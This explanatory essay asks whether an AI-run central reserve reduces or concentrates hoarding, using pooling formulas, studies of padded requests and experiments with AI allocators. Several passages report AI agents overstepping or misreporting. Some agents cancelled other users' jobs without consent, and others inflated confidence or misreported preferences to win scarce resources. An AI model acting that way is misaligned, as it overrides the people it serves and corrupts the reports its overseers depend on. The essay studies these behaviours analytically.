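# Whether a central reserve run by an AI reduces hoarding or concentrates it

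## Reserves, hoarding and who controls the stock

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. On each pass it picks a step, such as opening a file or a web page, carries it out and checks the result. This uses tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill for language models, and computing time on specialised chips (GPUs). The agent may also spend money directly, on advertising or a supplier's invoice. An organisation that runs many agents therefore has to budget for them much as it does for its human departments. It can predict some of what they will need, and it keeps a *reserve* of compute, tokens or money for needs it cannot forecast.

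In the simplest arrangement, each team keeps its own reserve. *Pooling* replaces these with one shared reserve, and someone has to decide who may draw on it. An AI could now make that decision. A central reserve run by an AI might leave less stock idle. It might also, or instead, put the idle stock under one controller, where it can do more harm.

### Why anyone keeps a reserve

Capacity may not be there when a team comes back for it. Goldman (2026) reported that teams compete for scarce GPUs even inside Nvidia, the company that designs them. Renting does not remove the problem. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) sorts commercial language-model services into tiers. A dedicated tier gives one customer its own GPUs and a reserved tier guarantees a rate of throughput, while on the standard tier customers share capacity and throughput varies with the load. A team with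 a deadline has a reason to pay for the guarantee. (A contract for "reserved capacity" is not by itself a reserve, since the customer may plan to use all of it every day. Only the part above the forecast covers surprises.)

Agents add another reason to hoard, because they often work under budgets that can cut them off. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe an engineering team that ran four research agents in late 2025 with no spending limit. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. A cap is the obvious remedy, and *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends budgets per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, with automatic cutoffs. It also recommends slowing agents gradually before shutting them off, so that tasks still finish under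 budget pressure. But a team whose agents might be cut off halfway through a job has an incentive to ask for more than it expects to use.

The same choice comes up inside a single task. *PORA* (2026), a paper on when extra reasoning pays off, treats it as a control problem. At each step *t* a controller observes the history so far, the remaining budget bₜ and the number of decision rounds left. It proposes either a short reasoning allowance ("preserve") or a long one ("spend"), and fixed budget rules turn the proposal into a grant. The charge cₜ then comes off the budget:

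bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ

Whatever the agent uses on an easy step is unavailable for a harder one later. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) tested models on sets of six problems under one shared budget. When the budget was very tight, models missed problems they could have solved by dividing it better, most often because they had used it up on the other problems.

### Sixteen teams

Suppose an organisation has 16 teams, each with its own agents. Each team forecasts that it will need 100 units of compute a week, with a standard deviation of 20. If need follows a bell curve, this means the team will use between 80 and 120 units in about two weeks out of three. Each team keeps two standard deviations, or 40 units, in reserve. Together, the teams hold 16 × 40 = 640 units in reserve, on top of 1,600 units of expected use.

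On the bell curve, a team needs more than 140 units in about 2.3% of weeks, or roughly once in 44. Each team can choose whether to cover that much. A team whose work can wait might settle for one standard deviation, and a team that runs a hospital's systems might want four. Whatever they choose, most of the reserve will sit idle most of the time, even when every team behaves well. On average, the 16 teams together draw about 125 of their 640 units in a week.

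### When a reserve becomes a hoard

*Hoarding* means holding more in reserve than the uncertainty justifies, or refusing to release it when someone else needs it. If a team's forecast still justifies 40 units and it holds 70, it is hoarding 30. A team with only 40 units is also hoarding if it knows by Thursday that the week is quiet and still turns away a neighbour that has run out. Each team runs short in only 2.3% of weeks, but if the teams' surprises are unrelated, at least one of the 16 runs short in about three weeks out of ten, nearly always while others have units to spare.

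Outsiders struggle to tell a justified reserve from a hoard, since both consist of idle machines. Whether the reserve is justified depends on the uncertainty the team faces, which the team itself usually knows most about. In a TechNewsWorld report on idle GPUs, one interviewee defended holding on to capacity that is hard to get back. He said the problem is that the team that sets the resource request is not the team that pays the cloud bill. As a result, nobody goes back to trim the padding, and the software that adds machines treats the inflated requests as real demand.

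The amounts may be very large. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports Cast AI's finding that GPUs average 5% utilisation across tens of thousands of clusters on the three biggest American clouds. Cast AI sells software for cutting cloud costs, so it gains from an alarming number. Bad scheduling or a slow data feed can also leave GPUs idle, so low utilisation doesn't prove hoarding. Still, the 16 teams would use about 71% of what they hold. For the same two-standard-deviation rule to produce 5% utilisation, the standard deviation of a team's need would have to be nine and a half times its average. Some workloads may vary that much, but it is hard to believe that the typical one does.

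### What an allocator does

An *allocator* is the person, rule or AI system that determines who receives resources from the pool, and a *requester* is a team or agent that asks for them. Many allocators are rules. For example, Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (2026) describes how a research institute allocates its GPUs using a scheduler based on time budgets and fair shares.

An AI allocator does more of a finance officer's job. It reads a request, say for 60 extra units to rerun a failed experiment, and weighs it against other requests, including any that may still come in that week. It grants all, part or none of the request, in tokens, computing time or money, and keeps the rest of the reserve. The owners (the organisation and the people who answer for its resources) may also issue a *recall*, an instruction to return or release part of the reserve, which the allocator is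 supposed to follow.

Software can enforce much of this mechanically. In Ye and Tan's scheme, every agent works under a contract that sets separate budgets for tokens, calls to outside services, computing time and dollars. Exceeding any one budget ends the contract, even if the agent has plenty left in the others. An agent that delegates work can't hand out more than it has. These rules limit the size of each grant, but they don't determine which requester deserves one. An organisation would want judgement for that decision.

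The allocator's judgement can be bad in two ways. *Misdirection* means that its own errors or biases send the reserve to the wrong uses. For example, it may favour long, confident requests over short ones from teams with a greater need. *Capture* means that someone other than the owners gains effective control of how the reserve is spent. A department that has learned how to get every request approved has partly captured the reserve, even if each grant looks reasonable by itself.

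### AI systems with budgets

In corporate treasury, the department that manages a company's cash, AI systems so far mostly monitor and make recommendations. *Bank of America wants AI to do treasury's grunt work* (Estrada, 2026) describes a new tool that analyses a client's payments and working capital, and cites Deloitte's view that agentic AI has moved "beyond pilots" to running whole workflows such as cash-flow forecasting. PwC and OpenAI sell payments and treasury agents that execute the work while PwC's employees supervise (Crosdale, 2026, *PwC, OpenAI Prep AI Treasury Agents*).

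The nearest commercial product to an AI allocator may be the "Liquidity Rebalancing Agent" from the payments company Ripple. According to Ripple Treasury, it monitors every account, ranks the possible sources of funds and proposes a set of transfers that meets the client's targets within its limits. Daodu (2026), in *Ripple Just Put AI Agents Inside Its Treasury Software*, reports that a person must approve every action the company's new treasury agents propose, including these transfers.

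Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, gives the agents direct control of money. For its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, started five businesses apiece on November 30, 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and the ability to launch sub-agents. All 15 lost money, between $18 and $503 each. Andon Labs also runs shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent there directs sub-agents for procurement, logistics and customer messages, with no human decision-makers. The sums are small, but the lead agent already has roughly the role a central allocator would have.

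### Deciding and moving

Ripple's product and Andon Labs' test differ in who has *custody*, the technical power to move the reserve, as distinct from the right to decide its use. Ripple's agent can work out the best transfer, but a person must release the money. Andon Labs' agents had the debit card, so they could move the money themselves.

The difference between the two is often a setting. Ripple Treasury lets clients switch on autonomy within limits they choose. Meow, which offers bank accounts for agents to operate, also restricts them by default. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) notes that agents can start a payment without a human prompt but cannot, by default, move the money alone. The account's owner sets the daily caps and per-transaction limits, as Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* explains. An organisation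 can thus transfer custody to an AI by changing a few permissions, perhaps without anyone regarding it as a decision about custody. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company that connects one AI to its email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can collapse decades of separate financial controls into a single identity.

Custody is one of three questions about a reserve that are easy to run together. The other two are how much the organisation holds in total, and how large the largest stock under one decision-maker is. For the 16 teams the answers look like this, on the assumption that their surprises are unrelated and so partly cancel, which brings the pooled reserve down to 160 units:

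| Arrangement | Total held | Largest stock under one decision-maker | Who can move it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 separate reserves | 640 | 40 | Each team, its own 40 |
| One pool, AI decides and has custody | 160 | 160 | The AI |
| One pool, AI decides, people have custody | 160 | 160 | Finance staff |

Pooling cuts the total by three quarters but makes the largest stock four times as large, so someone who worries about waste and someone who worries about power can both be right. Taking custody away from the AI does not by itself change either quantity, though it matters a great deal if the AI's judgement fails. Finance staff who distrust the forecasts might insist on a pool of 300 units, which would put custody in human hands but nearly double the stock.

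Under the definition, an AI allocator can hoard too. Suppose 16 teams each held 40 units, which was not hoarding because each had to cover its own surprises. The allocator then replaces their stocks with a central reserve of 400 units when 160 would be enough. The total falls from 640 units to 400, but the allocator is hoarding 240 of them.

The number of accounts can also overstate the number of independent decision-makers. In Andon Labs' test, 15 businesses each had a bank account with $1,000, so the largest stock in any one account was $1,000. But only three models ran the businesses. If one model has a blind spot that affects all five of its businesses, $5,000 is exposed to it.

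An organisation that wants the savings of pooling without an AI in sole charge has three main alternatives. It can keep a single central reserve and have human staff both hold it and decide how it is used. It can use layered approval, in which several reviewers in turn must approve a payment or grant before it goes out. Or it can use split custody, which divides either the power to move the reserve or the reserve itself among several holders. Layered approval and split custody both rely on the reviewers or holders not all failing together, so a *common-cause failure*, one fault that defeats several of them at once, removes that protection.

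## How pooling changes the total held in reserve

A pool can be smaller than the reserves it replaces because the teams' forecast errors partly cancel. In a week when one team needs 25 units more than it forecast, another probably needs less, and its unused units cover part of the overrun. The pool only has to cover the rest, which depends mainly on whether the teams tend to run over in the same weeks.

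### The pooling formula

The size of the pooled reserve is

R = kσ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Here R is the pooled reserve and n is the number of teams. The standard deviation of one team's weekly need is σ, and k is the number of standard deviations the organisation wants to cover. The correlation between any two teams' needs is ρ, which is 0 if the needs are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

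The expression under the root is the variance of the total (a variance is a standard deviation squared). Each of the n teams contributes σ² to it, plus ρσ² for each of the n − 1 other teams. Taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the total, and multiplying by k scales it to the cover the organisation wants.

For the 16 teams, σ is 20 and k is 2, so kσ is 40. If their needs are unrelated, the root is √16 = 4 and the pool is 160 units. At a correlation of 0.3, the root is √(16 + 240 × 0.3) = √88, or about 9.4, and the pool is about 375 units. At full correlation, the root is 16 and the pool is 640 units, the same as the separate reserves combined.

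| Correlation between teams' needs | Pooled reserve | Saving against 640 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 160 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 253 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 375 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 506 | 21% |
| 1 | 640 | none |

Even a weak correlation between teams' needs removes much of the saving from pooling, and adding more teams doesn't restore it. When needs are uncorrelated, 16 teams require 10 units each and 64 teams require only 5. With a correlation of 0.3, the reserve per team never falls below kσ√ρ, or about 22 units, however many teams join. It is already down to 23 units with 16 teams.

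A pool of the right size also runs short less often, in one week out of 44, whereas at least one of the 16 separate reserves runs short in about three weeks out of ten. However, a shortage in the pool may affect every team that needs extra. If the organisation assumes the teams' needs are unrelated and holds 160 units when the correlation is really 0.3, the pool runs short in about one week in five.

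### Why agents may all need more at once

Teams' needs can rise and fall together for ordinary reasons, such as a quarterly deadline or a security flaw that everyone must patch. Agents built on the same model add another reason. If a supplier changes its data format, agents in all 16 teams may misread the data and retry in the same way, and run over budget on the same afternoon.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) derives the same correlation term for agents that each either request one unit of a resource or stay out. Mori and Johnson also ran this as a game with three or four agents at a time. An agent scored a point for requesting when total demand stayed within capacity, and for staying out when demand exceeded it. With four agents and a capacity of two, random choice would overload the system in 31% of rounds. Smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and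 larger ones in 72.5%, though the runs also differed in other ways. Mori and Johnson think the agents saw the same short history, found the same pattern in the noise and all acted on it. That is plausible, but agents would also overload the system if each independently requested too often. Groups prompted to be optimistic overloaded it in 89% of rounds, and groups prompted to be cautious in 25%.

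Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. They gave each of 16 agents one job to run on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. In each of four rounds, an agent chose a server or waited. When a server had too many requests, a lottery decided which jobs it processed. They instructed each agent to finish its own job.

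In one version, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 first chose server A, which could take only six jobs, and server B went unused. The ten rejected agents then all moved to B, which could take only two, and A went unused. The remaining eight all went back to A. All 12 groups followed this sequence. Over those three rounds, 10 of the 24 slots went unused while agents were still waiting. A good split would have finished all the jobs in two rounds, but the agents needed four. When agents could not see the request counts, those rejected mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

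In another version, server A had failed and recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as down. Nine agents had one round left, and the servers could together complete eight jobs. All nine agents saw a record of one successful request at A. This helped some models a great deal, with GPT-6.1 Sol rising from 2.1 completed jobs to 6. But four of the five models now sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A, so they completed about six jobs and left B unused or nearly unused. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, leaned towards B and completed 4.9. If each of the nine agents had independently chosen A with the same probability, the best value would have been about 74%, and they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

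Ezaki and colleagues then put a random number in each agent's prompt, with no instructions for using it. Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Sol agents chose A almost equally often in both cases (160 and 158 of 216 decisions), so the average demand on each server hardly changed, but with different numbers the agents in a group no longer all made the same choice. The random numbers didn't have this effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, which chose A whatever number they saw.

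The same team compared agents with people in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Fifty agents running on one GPT model chose each day between two identical roads. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that other drivers might follow the tip. About 96% of the agents took the road the tip hadn't named, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Groups of 20 people who read the same tip and warning stayed near an even split, while groups of 20 agents did not.

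These experiments measure where agents send their demand, while the size of a pool depends on how much they demand in total. An allocator that sees every pending job could divide the jobs between the servers and avoid this waste. Ezaki and colleagues propose testing a coordinating AI against a simple scheduler on that task. But dividing jobs differently can't reduce total demand when all 16 teams need more tokens at once. Although the experiments don't give a value of ρ for such a surge, they make zero a poor default for an organisation whose teams all run the same model.

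### Firms that share cash between divisions

A firm with several divisions can pool cash in much the same way, by using one division's spare cash to pay for another's investment. In a 2010 paper on listed American companies, Ran Duchin tested whether this lets such firms hold less cash. To measure how closely the divisions' needs move together, Duchin used single-industry firms as stand-ins for the divisions, and worked out from their yearly averages how far the imperfect correlation between divisions smoothed the whole firm's investment opportunities and cash flow. *Do All Diversified Firms Hold Less Cash?* (Atanasova, Gatev and Li, 2015) reports that a rise of one standard deviation in the correlation of investment opportunities went with 4.4% more cash at the average firm. The formula also predicts larger reserves when needs are more closely correlated.

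Diversified American firms hold about half as much cash as specialised ones. Nguyen, Cai and McColgan (2017) confirmed this for 4,560 firms between 1990 and 2009 in *How firms manage their cash flows*. Pooling alone can hardly explain a gap this large, because diversified firms typically have only two or three divisions. The formula gives a saving of 29% for two equal divisions with unrelated needs and 42% for three, though divisions whose needs move in opposite directions could save more. Some of the rest probably comes from how specialised firms finance themselves. Nguyen and colleagues found that these firms spend more on investment than their operations bring in, raise outside money to cover the difference and keep some of it as cash. Diversified firms are also larger on average and may find it easier to borrow or sell assets in an emergency.

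The evidence from outside America is weaker. Atanasova and colleagues studied 21,108 firms in 17 countries from 1998 to 2013. Diversified firms held 14.8% of their assets in cash and specialised firms held 18.9%, so diversified firms held about a fifth less. This is close to the 19% reduction the formula gives for two equal divisions with a correlation of 0.3, but the match may be a coincidence, since firms hold cash for many reasons. When the researchers repeated Duchin's test, a rise of one standard deviation in correlation was associated with only 0.14% more cash. They note that this estimate is too low because most of their firms have a single division and so no correlation to measure.

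They also looked for when the saving disappears. In a comparison especially relevant to an allocator, they scored each firm on whether its internal transfers had favoured the divisions with better investment opportunities. Among firms that scored well, those with the least correlated divisions held 1.08 percentage points less of their assets in cash than those with the most correlated. Among firms that scored badly, those with the least correlated divisions held 0.03 points more. On this comparison, a firm that sends money to the wrong divisions gets no saving from pooling. Regressions that adjust for other differences between firms showed a weaker pattern than the researchers expected.

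Foreign competition had a clearer effect. At the average level of import competition, the link between correlation and cash shrank by 83%. A firm that keeps cash to survive a price war needs it no matter how well its divisions' investment needs offset each other. The paper's abstract also emphasizes corporate governance, but most of those results are not statistically significant.

### Padded requests at Google

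Data centres are a closer match for pools of compute. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's internal cloud, where whoever submitted a job had to set limits on the processor time and memory it could use. The system might slow down or kill a job that went over, so "a rational user will deliberately overestimate". Google charged users for what they reserved, whether or not they used it, and gave them quotas. Both measures helped only a little, because a crash was far worse for users than a padded request. So the unpaid cloud bill that TechNewsWorld's interviewee blamed can't fully explain padding.

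Autopilot is software that sets the limits automatically from each job's past consumption. The researchers compared 20,000 jobs by their slack, the share of the memory limit that a job doesn't use. Average slack was 60% for jobs with manual limits enforced strictly, and 46% for those with manual limits enforced only when memory was scarce. Under Autopilot, it was 31% with a simple statistical method and 23% with machine learning.

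Jobs that suit automation may have less slack to begin with, so Rzadca and colleagues followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after, and it stayed low. At those averages, the limit for a job that uses 100 units would fall from 400 to 125. The jobs' total unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Autopilot also reduced tenfold the number of jobs that suffered badly from running out of memory, so the smaller reserve did not lead to more crashes.

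Autopilot produced this saving by setting each job's request itself instead of leaving that to the requester. It did not pool, since it sizes each job separately and uses no information from one job to size another. Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Take it to the Limit*, tested something closer to a pool, also at Google. Their software predicts the peak combined use of all tasks on a machine, which is lower than the sum of their separate allocations, and uses the difference to fit in more work. On machines serving Google's own production work, this raised usable processor capacity by 10–16%. The two papers measure different resources, so the comparison is rough, but padded requests seem to have wasted more at Google than the lack of pooling did.

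### How the stock grows back

Pooling removes each team's reserve but not its reasons for wanting one. Suppose eight of the 16 teams each need 25 extra units in the same week. They need 200 units and the pool holds 160, so the allocator gives each team 80% of its request, or 20 units. If one team asked for 33 units instead, it would get the full 25 it needs, and the other seven would drop to about 19. If all eight asked for 50, each would get 20 again, but the allocator would record demand of 400 units in a week when the teams needed 200.

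Economists know this behaviour from supply chains, where Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analysed it in 1997 as one source of the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer purchases cause large swings in orders further up the chain. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) lists rationing among the key drivers they identified, along with price changes, batched orders and the way firms read demand signals. Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere showed in 1999 that many ways of dividing scarce supply reward buyers for ordering more than they want, and that a supplier using such a rule may build more capacity than it would if buyers ordered honestly.

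The same thing can happen to the pool's target. An allocator that sees only requests has to estimate σ from their size. If every team asks for 50% more than it needs, the allocator estimates σ as 30 instead of 20, and the formula gives 240 units instead of 160. The requests may also look correlated when the needs are not, because teams have the most reason to pad when they all expect a shortage. If the apparent correlation also rises to 0.3, the target becomes 563 units, which is three and a half times the reserve the teams' actual needs require and close to the 640 they held before pooling.

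This effect is limited because a pool of 240 units rarely runs out when 160 would be enough, and a team that expects to get whatever it asks for has little reason to exaggerate. But the owners may then notice the idle stock and cut the pool, which brings back rationing and exaggerated requests.

If the owners refused to pay for padding, they would probably lose some good projects too. Rick Antle and Gary Eppen examined a similar problem in 1985, in a model where a manager knows more about a project's return than the owner does. The owner can remove padding only by setting a stricter test for all requests, which also turns away some worthwhile projects. The owner's best policy is to accept some padding and forgo some good projects. An organisation whose teams know their own needs best should therefore expect its real total to settle above 160 units, even if it manages the pool well.

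Teams can also rebuild their own reserves without the allocator seeing them, most easily by padding their forecasts. If each of the 16 teams forecasts 110 units a week when it expects to use 100, the extra 160 units count as ordinary budget. The organisation then holds 320 units in reserve but records only 160. At 30 hidden units per team, the total is back at 640. If the teams' needs have a correlation of 0.3, the pool is larger, and 17 hidden units per team are enough to cancel the saving.

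A team may be able to hoard without padding anything. The figure of 160 units holds only if teams with a quiet week give up the unused part of their ordinary 100 units. If they all keep it, the pool has to cover every overrun in full and needs about 220 units. Money and prepaid tokens are easy to keep this way. Unused computing time is lost, so a team that wants to hoard compute has to keep the machines, perhaps by running low-value jobs on them.

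The allocator may add to the stock too. Autopilot's statistical method estimates how much a job needs, adds a safety margin of 10–15% (less for large jobs), and then uses the highest recommendation from the past hour. Suppose an allocator put the same margin on both the 16 teams' 1,600 units of expected use and the 160-unit pool. That margin would be 176 to 264 units, more than the pool itself. An allocator whose owners notice every shortage but few idle machines has as much reason to add a margin as any team. Owners can set rules for when it must release the margin, and researchers have tried such rules on an AI in the lead role.

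### Whether AI agents exaggerate

So far, people have done all the padding. AI requesters might pad less, since they have no careers to protect, or more, if they pursue their tasks single-mindedly. The available experiments test parts of this question, and some show a reserve running down or a target rising without any false claims.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents a private battery each and one shared reserve. Each agent had to keep its own electricity running. By day it could store surplus energy in its battery or contribute it to the reserve, and at night it could draw on both. The rules capped each request to the reserve at what the agent still needed after using its battery. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full.

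When the agents' demand was no higher than the reserve's maximum refill rate, they kept the reserve healthy. When demand was 10% or 20% higher, agents on all three model families (from OpenAI, Google and xAI) drew the reserve below the level at which it refilled fastest, and so had less energy later. At 20%, this happened within five to seven rounds. The agents could have avoided it by cutting flexible demand or contributing more, and the researchers calculated that a single planner would have sustained the reserve under the same rules. A weekly compute budget refills at the same rate however much of it is used, so overuse should do less damage there. But agents can evidently deplete a shared stock even when their requests are honest, if nobody has the job of refusing some of them.

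In *MANGO Arena* (2026), AI agents ran companies in a simulated supply chain. The variance of the AI retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times the variance of customer demand. A simple rule that restores stock to a fixed level also amplified the variance, by a factor of 6 to 7. The agents tended to run down their stock and then order in bursts, although bulk orders saved them nothing. They mostly used the shared message board to share their orders, stock and forecasts, and screening found no side deals. Even so, an allocator that judged uncertainty by requests like these would hold far too much. Requests with four times the variance of the real need would double its reserve target.

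Other tests of ordering agents point to similar noise. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* describes agents whose decisions vary from run to run even when demand and stock levels are identical. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites findings that AI agents, like human players, don't fully count what they have already ordered but not received. A requester that did this would ask the pool for 30 units, then ask again while they were still on the way.

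The evidence that scarcity makes agents less honest is weak. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI traders low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a message that an AI judge labelled misaligned. With other AI models as judges, the odds ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 and was no longer statistically significant. The traders may have misstated facts to get supplies, or they may just have skipped checking them.

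Incentives have a much stronger effect. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that submit ranked preferences to a central system, which assigns places. Under the "Boston" rule, which fills first choices first, an agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, and the agents did so thoroughly. Under rules that make honest reporting the best strategy, the agents reported honestly more reliably than people do, though some models were exceptions.

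*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing inflated requests. Six agents each produced a piece of work and stated how confident they were that it was useful. The two most confident then got scarce further processing. The experiment held each agent's work, evidence and initial confidence fixed, so that only the final report could change. When agents learned that winning a slot was all that counted, their stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the eligible agents moved past the cutoff. An agent might treat a request for 60 units of compute differently from a statement of confidence, and some coding agents never asked for more budget at all, but the incentive is the same one the eight teams faced.

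A penalty for inaccuracy helped less than one might hope. The researchers added a score that rewards accurate confidence, and the inflation fell to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents still crossed the cutoff. The reason is simple. Suppose an agent needs to exaggerate by d to win a slot worth b to it. The score costs it ηd², where η is the weight of the penalty, so exaggerating pays whenever

b > ηd²

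With η = 1 and a slot worth 0.05, an agent gains from any exaggeration of up to 0.22 that wins it the slot. A heavier penalty narrows that range but never eliminates it, because an agent just below the cutoff needs only a tiny exaggeration, and the penalty, which scales with the square of the exaggeration, is then almost zero.

Zhou and colleagues reduced exaggeration by deducting the value of the slot from the winner's payoff, so that an agent gained only from being accurate. In a version where agents could look up the payoff of each possible report, this cut the share that crossed the cutoff from 75.3% to 2.1%. A more elaborate scheme, which also deducted the losses each agent's selection caused the others, cut it to 0.8%. Both schemes depend on deducting the right amount, since any remaining benefit makes it worthwhile to exaggerate near the cutoff again. To use them on a pool of compute,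 the allocator would have to know what 60 extra units are worth to a team with a deadline, and the team has a strong incentive not to reveal this.

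## How well an AI allocator spends a shared budget

An allocator with accurate information about what extra units were worth to each team could also send them where they would do the most good. This is the main argument for putting an AI in charge of a pool. The AI can read and compare every request and cut the least valuable work, whereas an agent that serves one team has information mostly about that team's jobs.

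*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well AIs allocate a shared overnight budget of tokens. In each of 25 scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs that together needed more tokens than the budget held. The study compared a single AI that served everyone, which it calls a coordinator, with a team of separate agents, one for each researcher. The agents could message each other in some runs but not in others.

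### One night with 100 million tokens

In one scenario, four users share 100 million tokens and have 92 jobs that need 288 million.

| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user told the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadia | 40 tests | 72 million | Evidence for Monday's launch review, and every gap will raise questions |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | For the final version of a paper; later runs add less |
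| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as you need |
| Rosa | One job in two stages | 90 million | Friday is fine |

All the jobs start automatically within 25 minutes, and each needs 15 hours. Together they use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so if nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, with Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs each about a third done. Someone has to cancel most of the work early. Judging by the messages, a sensible plan would run all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments, which would use 99 million tokens, and cancel the rest.

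The score is the value of the finished jobs divided by the value of the best feasible plan. Nadia's and Omar's jobs earn 0.4 points each, and Rosa's two stages earn 12 each. The points for Viktor's runs fall from 2.6 for the first to finish to 0.15 for the tenth, so the first five earn 82% of the total for all ten. The researchers then multiplied each user's points by a priority weight. The agents never saw these numbers and had to infer what mattered from the messages. Because the values are somewhat arbitrary, Paliskara and colleagues rescored every scenario with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority. The number of scenarios the coordinator won hardly changed.

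Averaged over the scenarios, Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 64% of the optimum as coordinator, 30% as a team of agents that could talk and 7% as a team that could not. The smaller Sonnet 5 reached 32%, 12% and 2%. Both models did clearly better as coordinator, but the choice of model mattered about as much as the arrangement, since Opus 5 agents that talked did nearly as well as a Sonnet 5 coordinator.

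The teams failed largely because nobody made the necessary cuts. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Any agent could cancel any job. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or paused other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a night, while Opus 5 agents never did. Nights when this happened usually scored higher than other nights in the same scenario.

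### A team with a lead

Unlike the teams, the coordinator decided alone and started with all the information. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers added a lead agent to the Claude teams. The lead had no jobs of its own and had to learn about the work from the other agents. In one version, only the lead could change jobs. In the other, it had the final say but every agent kept its tools.

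Every version with a lead beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. In some versions, the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per token, whatever it thought of an agent's helpfulness, and to treat giving a user nothing as normal. With that instruction, both kinds of lead also beat the coordinator with four or eight users. The comparison is a little unfair to the coordinator, because the researchers asked it only to do its best for everyone but warned every lead against equal shares. So 64% may understate what a well-instructed coordinator could do. The result also suggests that an allocator may not need custody, at least when the requesters cooperate.

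Another optional instruction, aimed at hoarding, warned the lead that unspent budget scores zero. For any reserve it kept, the lead had to name the specific risk covered and set a release time, the latest time at which the held work could start and still finish before the deadline. At that time, the lead had to give the reserve to the best unfunded job without waiting for another check-in. For example, an allocator for the 16 teams might hold 60 units in case an experiment fails. If a rerun takes two days and the week ends on Friday evening, the allocator would give those units to the next request on Wednesday evening.

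The researchers tried this clause together with a deference clause, which told the users' agents to report their numbers promptly, follow the lead's allocation and reopen it only for new facts. Adding both clauses to the value instruction changed the average score by less than 0.01, where 1 is the optimum. This doesn't show that release times are useless, because the test left so little time to hold a reserve that a rule for releasing it had little chance to matter. The lead's brief implies a start at about 17:30, the deadline was 09:00, and a job needed 15 hours at its planned number of workers. The lead could therefore delay a job by only about half an hour unless it added workers. The average also combines two models, two kinds of lead and three team sizes, so gains in some cases may have offset losses in others.

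A second test suggests that a ranking of priorities matters more than who makes it. Four users each wanted a code fix merged before a release, but their agents had to share one or two test machines. Opus 5 achieved 92% of the best value as coordinator and 81% as a team. The team reached 97% when it had a lead and both the lead and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority. Opus 5 agents that knew the order but had no lead did about as well. An organisation that can publish its priorities in advance may therefore get much of the benefit without a central allocator. Publishing priorities is harder for a reserve, because a reserve exists for needs that nobody has ranked yet.

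The coordinator's job was also easier than a real allocator's would be. Its opening message listed every user's needs, including Rosa's admission that Friday was fine. A team that wants its job done tonight has good reason not to admit that it can wait, but nobody in this study was trying to deceive the coordinator. All the jobs were known at the start, so the coordinator never had to decide how much to hold back for unexpected ones. Paliskara and colleagues did not aim to measure hoarding, and a low score could mean either that an agent held tokens back or that it spent them on the wrong jobs.

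### Six problems on one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) used the six-problem test mentioned earlier to measure how much a model loses by dividing a budget badly. The shared budget was 20% or 80% of what the model used when it had no limit. The study also ran each problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels, to find how often the model solved it at each level. It then used those success rates to compute the best way to divide the shared budget, trying all 46,656 combinations.

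This best-allocation reference did better than the model's own division of the budget in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons covered six models, three subjects and two budget levels, with and without tools. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 problems out of six.

An equal split worked surprisingly well. At the looser budget and without tools, it beat the models' own division for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, though the results section lists four. At the tight budget, an equal share was sometimes too small to solve anything. For GPT-5.5, it was 38 tokens per mathematics problem.

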